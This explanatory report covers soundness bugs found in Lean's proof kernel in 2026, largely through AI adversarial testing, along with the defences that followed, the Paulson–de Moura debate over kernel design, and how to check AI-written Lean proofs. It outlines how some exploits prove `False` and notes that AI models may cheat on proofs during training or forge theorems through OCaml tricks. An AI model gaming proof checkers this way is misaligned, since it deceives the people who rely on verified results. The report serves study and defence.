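| March | Stérin | Claude Opus 4.6 | Rocq (7 proofs of `False`), nanoda (2), lean4lean (1) | does not apply | does not apply |
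| 22 July | Hulin | GPT-5.6 Sol | free variables in opaque declarations | no | not recorded |
| 25 July | Kumar | not named | phantom parameters in nested types | yes | yes, but not by a week-old version |
| by 1 August | Selsam | OpenAI cybersecurity model | universe levels | yes | yes |
| by 1 August | Selsam | OpenAI cybersecurity model | name clash in nested types | no | yes |
| by 1 August | Selsam | OpenAI cybersecurity model | module system | no | yes |
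| 21 August | Selsam | OpenAI internal models | cached equality test | yes | yes |
| 21 August | Selsam | OpenAI internal models | test for propositions | yes | no |
| 21 August | Selsam | OpenAI internal models | reference counts in the runtime | not recorded | unaffected |
| 9 September | Trail of Bits | GPT-5.6 | string slicing in compiled code | no, because of the extra axiom | does not apply |

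Between 22 July and 21 August, Lean's developers released fixes for eight known soundness bugs, including those in the module system and the runtime. The pace then seems to have slowed. The release notes for version 4.34.0, from 14 September, describe the three August bugs again but report no new way to prove `False` through the kernel. In October, de Moura (2026) wrote in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents were "very effective at finding vulnerabilities" in Lean's software, but the only kernel bugs he mentioned were those in his two August postmortems. In early December, when Lean 4.36.0 was in use, Breitner (2026) described "a short spike of bugs" in Lean's kernel, its other checkers and other proof assistants in *Riemann con leche*.

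People disagree about whether the models ever looked for such bugs without being asked. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, Max writes that it is unclear whether OpenAI found all of its bugs on purpose, or whether some came up when a model in training cheated on its proofs. The 4.34.0 notes attribute the three August bugs to "AI adversarial testing", which suggests that at least those came from a deliberate search. Breitner has not yet seen an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without an explicit request, only "publicity stunts" that made an agent look sneaky, but he may not know what happens inside OpenAI's training runs.

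### How many bugs remain

The list is a better guide to where the kernel is weak than to how many bugs remain. The Collatz bug and the name clash were both in the code for nested types, and the equality test bug took effect through a faulty recursor. Two others, in the universe levels and the test for propositions, came from confusing propositions with data. This pattern fits Breitner's 2024 guess about inductive types, but it may also reflect where people searched, since the Collatz proof had just drawn attention to that code.

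Ecologists have a method for estimating how many fish are in a lake, and it could in principle work for bugs. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back, and count how many of the next catch have marks. With bugs, two teams would search the same version of the kernel separately. Suppose that the first team finds 6 bugs and the second finds 5, with 3 on both lists. (The numbers are invented.) The second team found half of the first team's bugs, so it probably found about half of all the bugs, and the estimated total is

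6 × 5 / 3 = 10

Together the teams know of 8 bugs, which leaves about 2.

This calculation doesn't work for the 2026 searches because Lean's developers fixed each bug soon after they heard of it, so later searchers could not find it again. The lack of overlap between the lists is therefore not evidence of how many bugs there are in total. Even a proper experiment would probably underestimate the total, because two teams with similar models would tend to find the same easy bugs and miss the same hard ones, which would increase the overlap and lower the estimate.

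The small number of new bugs reported in the autumn is hard to interpret because nobody has published how many hours or attempts went into each search, or how many searches found nothing. If the searches continued with the same effort and stronger models, the small number would be good evidence that few bugs remained that the models could find. But the release notes would look much the same if Selsam and others had turned to different work.

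De Moura expects future problems to come increasingly from outside the checking algorithm. He argues that once a checker has a formal proof of consistency, any remaining soundness bugs are most likely to be in Lean's compiler or runtime, including the code for large numbers. The reference-count bug and the risk from old versions of GMP were both of this kind.

A count of checker bugs also leaves out misleading formal statements, because checkers aren't meant to catch them. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately misstated the Goldbach conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The formal statement replaced exact equality with a subtraction that stops at zero, so the primes 3 and 3 satisfied it for every even number from 6 upwards. Comparator's public website ran six kernel checks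 on the proof under Lean 4.36.0, and all six correctly accepted it.

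## How Lean's checking was strengthened after the bug

Lean's developers fixed the Collatz bug on the day Gopinathan reported it. Over the following weeks, they also added more tests, put extra checks inside the kernel and made wider use of other checkers to guard against bugs that nobody had found yet.

### The Kernel Arena

The Lean Kernel Arena runs many checkers on the same collection of exported proofs and publishes the results. Breitner (2026) was already discussing the arena with other developers in January, in the Lean forum thread *Lean Kernel Arena*, and by late February the arena had five checkers. An undated earlier version of the site, preserved on Lean Kernel Arena's page *Checker "sonanoda"*, had 102 proofs that a checker must accept and 49 that it must reject. By late November, the collection had grown to 150 proofs that a checker must accept and 97 that it must reject, plus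 30 unusual cases in which either answer is allowed, and the arena had 36 checkers.

The Arena ranks checkers first by how few invalid proofs they accept, then by how few valid ones they reject, and then by speed. A checker can decline a test, for example because it lacks some feature, without being marked wrong.

In the November results, 27 of the 36 checkers accepted no invalid proof, and 11 of those correctly answered all 247 tests that have a right answer. The other nine checkers each accepted between one and six invalid proofs. The table shows a selection.

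| Checker | Language | Invalid proofs accepted (of 97) | Valid proofs rejected (of 150) | Tests declined (of 247) | Time for mathlib |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| official kernel, 4.35.0 | C++ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33.7 min |
| nanoda | Rust | 0 | 0 | 2 | 16.0 min |
| nano-lean | Rust | 0 | 0 | 0 | 63 s |
| lean4lean | Lean | 0 | 7 | 0 | 40.3 min |
| vow-lean-kernel | Vow | 2 | 1 | 44 | ran out of time |
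| metalean-fast | Lean | 5 | 1 | 6 | rejected it |

Two of the tests come from the Collatz episode. The first is the exploit itself, which 31 checkers now reject. Only metalean-fast accepts it, and the remaining four give no verdict. This test guards against the same mistake in other checkers, and against its return in the official kernel if someone rewrites the code for nested types. The second test is Adjedj's definition, which passed the first repair but is not known to give a proof of `False`. Checkers may accept or reject it; 17 accept it, 17 reject it, and two decline.

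The even split reflects the lack of an exact written specification for Lean checkers, a problem Breitner raised in February. The official kernel serves as one, but some of its behaviour may be accidental. In January, for instance, nanoda accepted "theorems" whose statements were not propositions. James Hanson asked whether this mattered, and Breitner agreed that one could not prove `False` with it. He still wanted the checkers to agree, because there was little besides the official kernel to go by. Chris Bailey had added the missing check to nanoda within half an hour of Hanson's question.

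The Arena tests only one stage of checking, in which a checker accepts or rejects an exported file. Jason Rute proposed adding attacks on other stages, such as a submission that removes the theorem it was supposed to prove or tries to change files on the computer. Breitner preferred to keep the Arena a "nice safe walled garden" and leave those attacks to other tools.

A good score is also easier to get than it may look, because anyone can download most of the tests and correct a checker until it passes them. A checker's description can't replace testing either. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* describes that program as "sound-by-construction on what it accepts", but the program accepts two of the invalid proofs.

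The 36 entries include far fewer than 36 independent designs. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanobruijn"* says that program started as a copy of nanoda's code, and several other entries appear, from their names, to be versions of checkers already on the list. Some checkers are now advertised as independent. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"* describes its program as written from scratch and "Not a nanoda fork". A user choosing a second checker would benefit from looking at where its code came from before considering its rank.

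### Whether mathlib relied on the bug

The Arena also helps to show whether any existing mathematics depended on the missing check, as Lean users had worried in July. One of its tests is a complete export of mathlib. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"* gives its size as 5.9 gigabytes, or 112.1 million lines. In the November results, 25 checkers accepted the whole export, and all 25 also rejected the Collatz exploit.

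This is strong evidence that mathlib did not depend on the bug. The repair only made the kernel stricter, so it would now reject a definition that relied on the bug. The repaired kernel also accepts the Arena's exports of Lean's standard library and of CSLib, a computer science library.

The evidence covers the version of mathlib that the Arena exported with Lean 4.36.0, not the one people were using in July. Someone could have removed an offending definition between the two versions, but this is unlikely because the elaborator would have stopped an ordinary author from writing one. The evidence does not cover private projects, so their owners have to recheck them with a repaired kernel to be sure they are unaffected.

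### Checking the recursors

The most important new checks inside the kernel are on recursors, the rules for computing with an inductive type. The kernel generates these rules itself, and until August it added them to the environment without checking them. According to The Lean Language Reference, change #14808 in Lean 4.33.1 made the kernel type-check the recursor's type and check that applying each computation rule never changes a value's type.

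The natural numbers show what can go wrong. Write M n for the type of the result at n. The recursor takes a starting value a and a step s, and produces a function F:

```
a : M zero
s : (n : Nat) → M n → M (succ n)
F : (n : Nat) → M n
```

The step needs two arguments, the number n and the result for n. The correct rule supplies both, and a faulty generator might leave out the second:

```
F (succ n) = s n (F n)     -- correct
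F (succ n) = s n           -- faulty
```

In the faulty rule, the left side has type `M (succ n)`, but the right side, `s n`, has type `M n → M (succ n)`, a function that still needs an argument. If F should return a number, the rule makes it return a function on numbers. The kernel has to compare the two types to detect this. Checking only that `s n` has some type would not be enough, because `s n` is a well-typed function.

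An exploit from August had this form. In the Lean Kernel Arena's test based on it, the step expects four arguments but the rule supplies three, so the next argument takes the place of the missing one. This lets the exploit turn a proposition into the type of truth values. Proof irrelevance then makes true equal to false, which proves `False`.

The check catches other wrong rules too, because M can be anything. Suppose a constructor `mk` takes two numbers and the rule passes them to the step in the wrong order. The result has type `M (mk y x)`, but the recursor's type requires `M (mk x y)`, so the kernel rejects the rule.

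The new check depends on the kernel's methods for finding types and comparing expressions. Two of the August bugs were in those methods, and a similar bug could cause the same error in both the generator and the check. The check still makes an attack harder. The missing-argument exploit contained padding that made the kernel's comparison succeed in one pass over the definition and fail in the next. An attacker now also has to make the comparison give the needed result in a further pass.

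Lean's developers also made several smaller changes with the same aim. The Lean Language Reference lists two for version 4.33.0. One makes the kernel test more of its own assumptions explicitly, and the other makes it check the types of temporary variables earlier. Such checks can produce an error message where a mistake would otherwise go unnoticed, although they cannot correct a wrong algorithm.

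### A limit on large numbers

A malicious proof could use a short expression to make the kernel try to calculate an enormous number. For example, 2^(2^40) takes up about 137 gigabytes in binary. Since version 4.33.1, the kernel rejects any natural number that takes up more than 128 megabytes, which is enough for more than 300 million decimal digits.

The limit stops a proof from tying up a computer indefinitely. According to The Lean Language Reference, it also keeps calculations within the range where GMP, the library that performs them, has been used extensively. It doesn't protect against a bug in GMP that affects numbers of ordinary size. An independent checker that uses different arithmetic code protects better against such a bug. The few users who need larger numbers can raise the limit.

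### More checkers by default

In August, Breitner introduced another checker, lean-inductive-models. According to the release notes for Lean 4.33.1, it caught both exploits that an OpenAI agent had written for the bug in the kernel's equality test. Its name suggests that it builds a model of each inductive type from simpler components, which would let it detect faulty recursors without relying on the kernel's code for generating them.

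The Arena's entry "ind-models" is probably the same program. It crashed on the missing-argument exploit in an earlier run, but by November it rejected that exploit and passed all 247 required tests. Because it is written in Lean, it offers less protection against bugs in Lean's compiler or runtime.

De Moura says that comparator.live, the public website that runs comparator, now uses nanoda by default. Lean's developers also follow changes to nanoda daily, so that comparator and Lean Eval, a public leaderboard of hard formalization problems, get its fixes soon after they appear.

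This would have been enough to stop Kumar's proof, which passed nanoda only in a week-old version, but not the August exploit, which used a single trick to get past both the official kernel and an up-to-date nanoda. Catching that exploit takes a third checker that does the relevant step differently, as lean4lean apparently did. Comparator.live has moved in this direction, running six kernel checks on Karazoupis's misstated Goldbach conjecture.

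### Proving a kernel correct

Tests can reveal a mistake in a checker, but passing them does not prove that there are no others. A formal proof could, if it established two things:

1. Whenever the checker accepts a proof, Lean's rules allow that proof.
2. Lean's rules do not allow any proof of `False`.

Together these imply that the checker never accepts a proof of `False`. The first, which failed in the Collatz bug, is about a program, while the second is about the logic.

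Carneiro's thesis settled the second question for Lean 3, assuming that an extension of standard set theory is consistent. As Carneiro describes it, the extension assumes that for every whole number n there are n inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sets so large that the usual axioms cannot prove they exist. Some such assumption is unavoidable because, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system as strong as Lean's cannot prove its own consistency. The thesis does not directly cover Lean 4.

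Lean4lean contains a description of Lean 4's logic, a checker, and a partly finished proof that the checker follows the logic. As of August, the proof did not yet cover inductive types. De Moura wrote that trying to finish this part would have exposed the Collatz bug, which lean4lean also had.

He is very probably right. Anyone completing the proof would have had to show that every expression in an accepted definition is well typed. For most expressions this follows from a check the program has just made, but the program made no such check on the argument of a phantom parameter, so the proof would have got stuck there. Carneiro had already found the overflow in Lean's record of variables this way. However, an unfinished proof can rule out bugs only in the parts it covers, and inductive types are among the hardest parts to cover.

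Lean4lean's checker now rejects all 97 invalid proofs in the Arena, including the Collatz exploit. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"*, it also rejects seven valid proofs, among them a 1.5-gigabyte export named "navier-stokes-euler". A soundness proof would not rule out wrongly rejecting valid proofs, since a program that rejected every proof would satisfy both conditions above.

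Verification moved quickly in the autumn. In October, de Moura announced that Lean now shipped with verified kernels.

A verified kernel still runs on unverified software. Jason Rute wrote on the Lean community's forum in May 2025 that users could trust even a verified checker only as far as they trusted everything it runs on. The reference-count bug from August is an example, because proving a checker's own code correct would not have prevented it. Candle leaves less software unverified because its compiler is verified too.

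Proving a kernel correct in Lean is also circular, because some kernel has to check the proof, and a soundness bug could let a false proof through. The risk is small when the people writing the proof are honest, because the known bugs need a deliberately constructed input. Checking the proof with several unrelated checkers would reduce the risk further.

### The Lean FRO's plans

Most of these defences help only people who know to use a second checker. In its roadmap for September 2026 to February 2027, the Lean FRO proposed making outside checking a routine part of working with Lean. The plan includes shipping comparator with Lean and adding a `lake check` command to Lake, Lean's build tool. The command would export a project and recheck it with the official kernel or another the user chooses. With `--paranoid`, it would run every kernel that comes with Lean.

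The roadmap also describes a way to build a project without running the kernel, leaving all the checking to `lake check` afterwards. This would make it clearer that a successful build is not the same as a checked proof, a distinction that many users miss. It would also create a new risk, because someone who builds a project this way and forgets to run `lake check` would have proofs that no kernel has checked.

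In his postmortem, de Moura wrote that the FRO was supporting experts who could find more bugs, write new kernels or work on the theory. In the roadmap, the FRO promises to continue this work and to keep collaborating with AI research teams, as it had already done with Selsam at OpenAI. Neither document gives a budget. The FRO depends on donations, and according to its *About* page, Amazon's automated reasoning group announced the largest in its history in July 2026. The page does not link the gift to kernel work. Alex Gerko's $5 million gift in 2025 was for new Lean features.

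In August, Kim Morrison launched Palomar, an FRO project that maintains a public registry of results checked in Lean. It deals with errors that no kernel can catch, such as a theorem that means less than its title suggests. For each result, Palomar publishes the exact formal statement, the libraries the statement depends on, and reviewers' comments. Readers who suspect such an error can start there, but someone still has to read the statement to find it.

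## The dispute over how much a kernel should contain

Lean's developers responded to the Collatz bug by adding checks to the kernel and running more checkers beside it, but Lawrence Paulson thinks the kernel does too much. In his post of 30 July, he argued that Lean's kernel handles inductive types and recursion itself, so a mistake there can make any statement provable. Isabelle and the HOL (higher-order logic) family of proof assistants construct the same things outside the kernel from a few basic rules. He borrowed Bertrand Russell's line that postulating what one wants has "the advantages of theft over honest toil".

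### What the honest toil consists of

Take the even numbers. A Lean user can define them with two constructors, one saying that 0 is even and the other that n + 2 is even if n is, and the kernel supplies the induction rule. In a HOL system one starts from an operation on sets,

Φ(X) = {0} ∪ {n + 2 : n ∈ X}

and defines the set E of even numbers as the intersection of all sets X for which Φ(X) ⊆ X. These are the sets that contain 0 and that contain n + 2 whenever they contain n. One can then prove that E is itself such a set. Induction is also a theorem. If a property holds for 0 and passes from n to n + 2, the numbers that have it form one of the sets X, and E lies inside every one of them.

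The method works because Φ is monotone, meaning that a larger X never gives a smaller Φ(X). Isabelle does the construction automatically, so its users also just list the cases. If the code that does this has a mistake, it fails to prove a theorem it needs, and the user sees an error. The dangerous type `Bad`, whose constructor takes a function from `Bad` to `Bad`, does not correspond to a monotone operation, so the construction fails and the kernel needs no special rule to reject the type.

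Recursive functions take more work. One chooses a relation under which every recursive call has a smaller argument, then proves by induction that a function satisfying the equations exists. Paulson compares this work to breaking rocks, but the implementers of Isabelle had to do it only once.

Type theory developed differently. Paulson's history, *50 years of proof assistants*, traces the logic of Rocq and Lean to the calculus of constructions, to which its developers added inductive definitions. In the 1980s, Paulson derived general recursion inside another type theory without adding any rules. Years later he found a paper that wrongly credited him with adding recursion to the theory.

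### Theorems without stored proofs

HOL systems and Isabelle follow a design called LCF, which Robin Milner invented to save memory, as Paulson (2022) recounts in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*. In 1972 Milner's first proof assistant, Stanford LCF, stored every proof in full on a machine that could address little more than a megabyte. Milner designed its successor to carry out each step of a proof and then store only the resulting theorem.

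The difficulty is to stop a program from simply declaring something a theorem. Milner designed a programming language, ML, in which a programmer can define an abstract type. Other code can use values of such a type but can create them only through the functions that the type's author provides. In an LCF system, theorems are an abstract type and those functions are the rules of inference. Two of the rules in HOL Light look roughly like this:

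```
REFL  : term -> thm           (* from t, make the theorem t = t *)
TRANS : thm -> thm -> thm     (* from a = b and b = c, make a = c *)
```

A tactic can be as complicated as its author likes, but it can obtain a `thm` only by calling functions like these. The ML compiler rejects code that tries to create the theorem 0 = 1 directly.

The same step looks similar in the two designs. Suppose `ab` proves a = b and `bc` proves b = c:

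```
TRANS ab bc                               (* HOL Light *)
theorem ac : a = c := Eq.trans ab bc      -- Lean
```

HOL Light runs the first line as a function call, which checks that the two middle terms match and returns the theorem a = c. It keeps no record of how it derived the theorem. In Lean, `Eq.trans ab bc` is a proof term. The kernel checks that it has the type a = c, and Lean stores it so that another program can recheck it later.

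Paulson concedes that an LCF system produces no certificate for a sceptic to check, but he doesn't think one is worth producing. In *Why don't you use dependent types?*, Paulson (2025) calls proof objects "completely unnecessary and a huge waste of space", and he returns to the point in *Why not just use Lean?* (2026). By July he was comparing them to a spare car that you tow everywhere on a trailer, only to find that it won't start.

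The complaint about space is much weaker than it once was. In reply to the April post on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, one commenter pointed out that Lean's kernel doesn't need a theorem's proof after accepting it. Another thought that LCF saved only a constant factor in memory, which mattered far more in the 1980s. A third found the complaint odd from a user of Isabelle, which itself uses a lot of memory. Storing proofs still takes space, but nanoda can check an export of all of mathlib in minutes.

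LCF also has a weakness, because its security depends on the programming language. Carneiro (2018), in *proof assistants and foundations of mathematics*, mentions known exploits of HOL Light through OCaml, the dialect of ML in which it is written, and the common view that users should take care not to trigger them. Older versions of OCaml, for example, let a program alter a string in place, and so change the name of a constant inside a theorem that HOL Light had already proved. OCaml also has a function, `Obj.magic`, that makes the compiler treat any value as having any type, including `thm`.

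No mathematician would do either by accident, but an AI model under pressure to produce a theorem might well do so, since a HOL Light proof is an OCaml program that runs alongside the kernel. Candle, a verified version of HOL Light, prevents this with its verified compiler.

### How the kernels compare

A commenter on Hacker News puts HOL Light's kernel at about 500 lines in a single file and notes that Lean's is spread over a directory of C++ files. Line counts depend on the language and programming style, so counting what each kernel has to handle is more informative. HOL Light has four kinds of term (variables, constants, function applications and function definitions), two kinds of type, ten rules of inference and three axioms. Lean's data type for expressions, which Carneiro prints in full, has twelve kinds. He uses only six for proofs about the logic. The other six include literal numbers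 and strings, local definitions, and the projections that were involved in the Collatz exploit.

| Task | HOL Light | Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Inductive types | code outside the kernel proves the theorems it needs | the kernel checks the definition and generates the recursor |
| Recursive functions | code outside the kernel proves that the function exists | the elaborator translates them, and the kernel computes with the result |
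| Large numbers | binary arithmetic through ordinary inferences | the kernel calls a library for big numbers |
| Showing that 2 + 2 equals 4 | a program assembles a proof from the basic rules | the kernel evaluates both sides |

Nanoda also has to do everything in the last column, because it checks the same logic. Its job is therefore about as large, even though it is written in Rust.

A small kernel is easier to prove correct. John Harrison, who wrote HOL Light, verified a simplified version of its core in 2006. The 2022 proof for Candle also covers the machine code. The proof for lean4lean was still unfinished when the Collatz bug appeared.

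In *Proofs*, Bernstein reports that he wrote proofs of the same theorems, about a decoding method used in cryptography, over 15 days in Lean and then over 12 days in HOL Light, which has a smaller kernel. The comparison is biased towards HOL Light, because by the second round he knew exactly what he had to prove, and he had used HOL Light for other papers. Still, it gives no sign that a small kernel makes the work much longer or harder, at least for an expert working on this kind of mathematics.

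### Why Lean builds recursion in

Paulson writes that he is not sure why type theories can't derive recursion from something more basic, and guesses that the reason is technical. Part of the reason is that Lean lets types contain numbers. `Vector Nat 4` is the type of lists of exactly four natural numbers. Joining two lists of length two gives a value of type `Vector Nat (2 + 2)`, and a user will want to pass it to a function that expects a `Vector Nat 4`. Lean's kernel accepts this because it computes 2 + 2 and gets 4, so the types match.

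If addition were a derived construction with only theorems about it, the user would have to cite the theorem 2 + 2 = 4 to convert the list, and the conversion would appear in every later statement about that list. HOL systems largely avoid this problem by keeping such numbers out of types, so users prove a list's length separately.

Some type theories are also too weak for inductive types to be constructed rather than postulated. Herman Geuvers proved in 2001 that in one theory without built-in inductive types, no encoding of the natural numbers allows a derivation of induction. A system like Lean therefore has to postulate something, but it doesn't have to postulate nested inductive types. For his soundness proof, Carneiro reduced Lean's inductive types to a few simple ones, including a general type of trees, and Lean 3 simulated nested types outside the kernel, though slowly and incompletely.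 Kernel support for nested types, which let the Collatz proof through, was therefore a convenience, and on this point the bug supports Paulson.

Defenders of built-in recursion also want to use computation inside proofs. In a technique called reflection, a user writes a program F, proves once that x has some property whenever F(x) returns true, and then lets the kernel run F on each x. According to a thread on Hacker News, Harrison doubted in 1995 that anyone had convincingly shown this to be useful. Georges Gonthier later used it in Coq (now Rocq) to prove that four colours are enough for any map, a proof that requires checking hundreds of cases by computer. One participant in the thread replied that an LCF system can do much the same by starting from the theorem F(x) = F(x) and using proved equations to rewrite the right-hand side until it reaches the answer. This is slower because every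 step is an inference, but it adds nothing to the kernel.

A system that stores its proofs has more reason to let its kernel compute. Working out 1,000 + 1,000 from the successor definition of addition takes about 1,000 rewriting steps. An LCF system performs these steps without storing them. If a system stored all its proofs and its kernel could not compute, it would have to write down every step, and long calculations would produce very large files. Lean stores only `rfl` as the proof, and each checker repeats the calculation.

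Paulson is thus partly right that proof objects lead to more features in the kernel. But a system can store proofs without a large kernel. Isabelle can optionally record proof terms, and Tobias Nipkow and Simon Roßkopf published a verified checker for them in 2021. Stored proofs and large kernels tend to go together in type theory mainly because its type checking needs computation anyway.

On Hacker News, some defenders of large kernels add that users of Rocq and Lean want to run their definitions as programs. Others reply that Isabelle also turns definitions into executable programs, without needing proof objects.

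### De Moura on certificates and metaprogramming

In a March 2026 blog post, *Who Watches the Provers?*, de Moura defended stored proofs as certificates that anyone can check with a separate program. In his August postmortem, he replied to the proposal to restrict metaprogramming by adding that stored proofs also isolate the kernel from untrusted code.

De Moura answered that this would not keep an attacker out. An attacker can write a compiled Lean file (`.olean`) directly or change the contents of the computer's memory. Both methods bypass the elaborator, so the kernel has to check alone, in its own process.

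He is right about soundness, as the Arena's test for the Collatz bug shows. The test is an exported file with no metaprogram in it. Restricting metaprogramming would also take a tool away from reviewers. Thomas, who co-wrote *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, proposes a metaprogram that turns every declaration in a suspicious proof back into source code and runs that code through the elaborator again. The malformed type in the Collatz proof fails this check.

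This reply is compatible with Paulson's view, since he did not propose restricting metaprogramming. LCF was designed so that users could run any ML program, with the kernel as the only safeguard. De Moura's argument also favours Paulson in one respect. If an attacker can send any expression to the kernel, every kernel feature is open to attack, and a well-behaved elaborator can't compensate for a complicated kernel.

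De Moura has the stronger argument on isolation. An exported Lean proof is data that a reader can check on a clean machine without running any of the author's code, whereas an ordinary HOL Light proof has to run as a program to produce a theorem. This difference matters a good deal when the author is an AI model or a stranger, though it hardly mattered when the authors were colleagues.

### Whether a second checker has ever helped

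Paulson remarked that he knew of no kernel error that an independent checker had detected, and de Moura cites a case from 2022 as a counterexample. The bugs found in the summer of 2026 are not further cases in Paulson's sense, because none was discovered when a checker rejected someone's proof. Such discoveries are bound to be rare even if checkers work well, because checkers mostly run on mathlib and other honest work, which almost never contains the strange declarations that trigger a soundness bug.

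A user who ran a second checker would still have been better protected. Four of the summer's bugs are known to have got past comparator when it used only Lean's kernel. A current version of nanoda caught three of them, including the Collatz bug, but missed the August bug in the test for propositions.

The three-out-of-four result comes from a small sample, and both programs have changed since. But the relevant alternative for a Lean user is having no second check, in which case all four would have succeeded.

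### What the bug records can show

The record of Rocq, which has a large kernel, suggests that larger kernels are more prone to soundness bugs. Its developers keep a public list of critical bugs, and Carneiro writes that regular news of them was one reason Lean's designers wanted a leaner kernel. Rocq lets users write recursive functions directly, so its kernel includes a guard checker to ensure that each one terminates. Mistakes in that checker have caused soundness bugs. Lean avoided the guard checker by using recursors, but this moved the difficulty to the code that generates them, where several of the 2026 bugs were found.

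HOL systems have had bugs too. Mark Adams, who wrote another HOL system, said on the Isabelle mailing list that most of them, and perhaps all, had at some time had errors in operations such as substitution. Even a 500-line kernel has to handle substitution correctly, and it is easy to get wrong. For example, for every number y there is a number x different from y. Replacing y with x without first renaming the original x gives "there is a number x different from x", which is false.

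Definitions can also introduce a contradiction in a system that derives everything. In 2015 Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu published a proof of `False` in Isabelle/HOL, the main version of Isabelle, using only two definitions. They declared a truth value c without defining it, and defined a type T whose members were "true" and c. Then they defined c as the statement that T has two different members. If c is true, T has only one member, so c is false. If c is false, T has two members, so c is true. Isabelle's checks had not detected that the definitions were circular, and its developers have since fixed this.

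Another Isabelle bug had little to do with logic. According to a Hacker News thread, the system checked several proofs in parallel and carried on as if a stuck proof would succeed. Makarius, Isabelle's long-time lead developer, once rated LCF-style systems on seven criteria, only one of which was kernel size. He gave an early LCF system top marks for kernel size and its use of ML, but a zero for its handling of definitions.

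Paulson says that Isabelle has had more bugs than HOL Light or HOL4, but far fewer than "certain other systems". He gives no counts, and counts would be hard to interpret because they depend on how many people looked for bugs and how hard they looked. A commenter on Hacker News found soundness bugs in about two of the main checkers for Metamath, a system so simple that a checker does little more than manipulate symbols. The commenter attributed this to few people using Metamath and even fewer reading the code. Stérin's March search found bugs in Rocq and none in Lean's kernel, but this was an equally poor guide to which was sounder.

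HOL Light's good record is somewhat stronger evidence than a short bug list alone would be, because people have examined its code closely. Bernstein (2026) says it has survived "particularly intense audits", and two teams have tried to prove its core correct, which requires examining every line. A fair test would give the same AI model the same time and equally good hints to look for bugs in HOL Light, Isabelle, Rocq and Lean. On present evidence, the smaller kernels would probably do better, but nobody can say by how much.

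Paulson also said in the mailing-list thread that he had never seen a soundness bug spoil a piece of work, but had seen many spoilt by unrealistic models or wrong axioms. That is probably still true for honest users. Kumar's proof is different because it relied almost entirely on the bugs.

### A smaller kernel behind the large one

Some work at the Lean FRO suggests that Lean could get part of what Paulson wants without giving up its logic. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes Breitner's lean-inductive-models as a step towards translating every inductive type into simpler forms after Lean has accepted it, and then checking the translation with a verified kernel for a simpler type theory. Users could still write nested types, and the large kernel would still check their work quickly, but a false theorem would also have to pass the verified kernel.

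This is close to what Lean 3 did, except that the translation runs afterwards, as a check, so it can be slow without delaying users. Like the old simulation, though, it might still fail on some legitimate definitions, and a user would then have to either rewrite the definition or trust the large kernel alone. A commenter on Hacker News would prefer to start with a simple logic and a small kernel, and add faster methods only after somebody has proved each of them correct. That would suit a new proof assistant better than Lean, whose users already have a very large library that depends on its kernel's features.

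## How to check an AI-generated Lean proof

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an internal AI model, about 45 percent of them with Lean code. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who runs the blog Xena, describes two quick reactions to such a release. One is that the papers with Lean code must be correct because Lean checked them. The other is that Lean had a soundness bug and AI models cheat, so the check means very little. Buzzard rejects both and proposes four questions to ask about a Lean proof, particularly one that an AI model wrote:

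1. Does the formal statement match the claim in the paper?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

As of mid-November, nobody had answered all four questions for many of OpenAI's papers, though Buzzard had no reason to expect failures. It makes sense to start with the statement, because the other three answers are of little use to someone who has misread it.

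### Reading the statement

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard gives a formal version that looks right at first glance. It amounts to this:

```
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ n a b c : Nat, 3 ≤ n → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this statement is false. The definition still compiles because Lean lets users define false propositions.

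Anyone who tried to prove this version would fail and probably discover the mistake. But someone could prove its negation in one line and announce a refutation of Fermat's Last Theorem, and every kernel would correctly accept the proof. A statement that is accidentally too strong is therefore most dangerous when somebody claims to have disproved it. The same risk applies to Collatz, where forgetting to exclude 0 makes the formal statement easy to disprove.

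A statement that is too weak causes the opposite problem. Karazoupis's misstated Goldbach conjecture, which passed six kernel checks, was of this sort. One can write such a statement as follows:

```
∀ n, 2 < n → n % 2 = 0 →
  ∃ p q, Nat.Prime p ∧ Nat.Prime q ∧ (p + q) - n = 0
```

Because the subtraction stops at zero, the primes 3 and 3 count as adding up to 100. Replacing the last equation with `p + q = n` gives the real conjecture. Trying a few small cases would reveal both this mistake and the one in the Fermat example.

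Many modern theorems are much harder to read. Buzzard mentions a proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that relies on more than 10,000 lines of new code because mathlib lacks some of the definitions it needs. The AI company Axiom recently announced that it had formalized the classification of finite simple groups. The file containing the statement imports over 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that matter, including those of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases that fit none of the infinite families. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully.

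He argues that the best evidence for the statement is that Axiom's code proves it. If the definition of one sporadic group were wrong, the real group would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false. This is a good argument against most accidental errors, but it doesn't rule out a definition so loose that it covers every group, which would make the classification trivially true. It also assumes that the proof the kernel accepted is valid.

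Sometimes the Lean code proves a different result from the one the paper announces. Buzzard counts around 38 such cases among the 290 OpenAI theorems that come with Lean code, or 13 percent. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, without restrictions, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. Buzzard calls that result impressive in its own right. On Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) named OpenAI's document on the homotopy hypothesis, a problem in topology, as probably another case.

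The mistake can also be in the description of a problem. In February, a member of the Lean community forum shared a website that listed "Green's Problem" as solved. Paul Lezeau pointed out that the theorem was only a trivial upper bound, already in the literature, and that somebody had wrongly labelled it as open research. Even a perfect proof checker could not have detected this error, because the formal statement and its proof may both have been correct.

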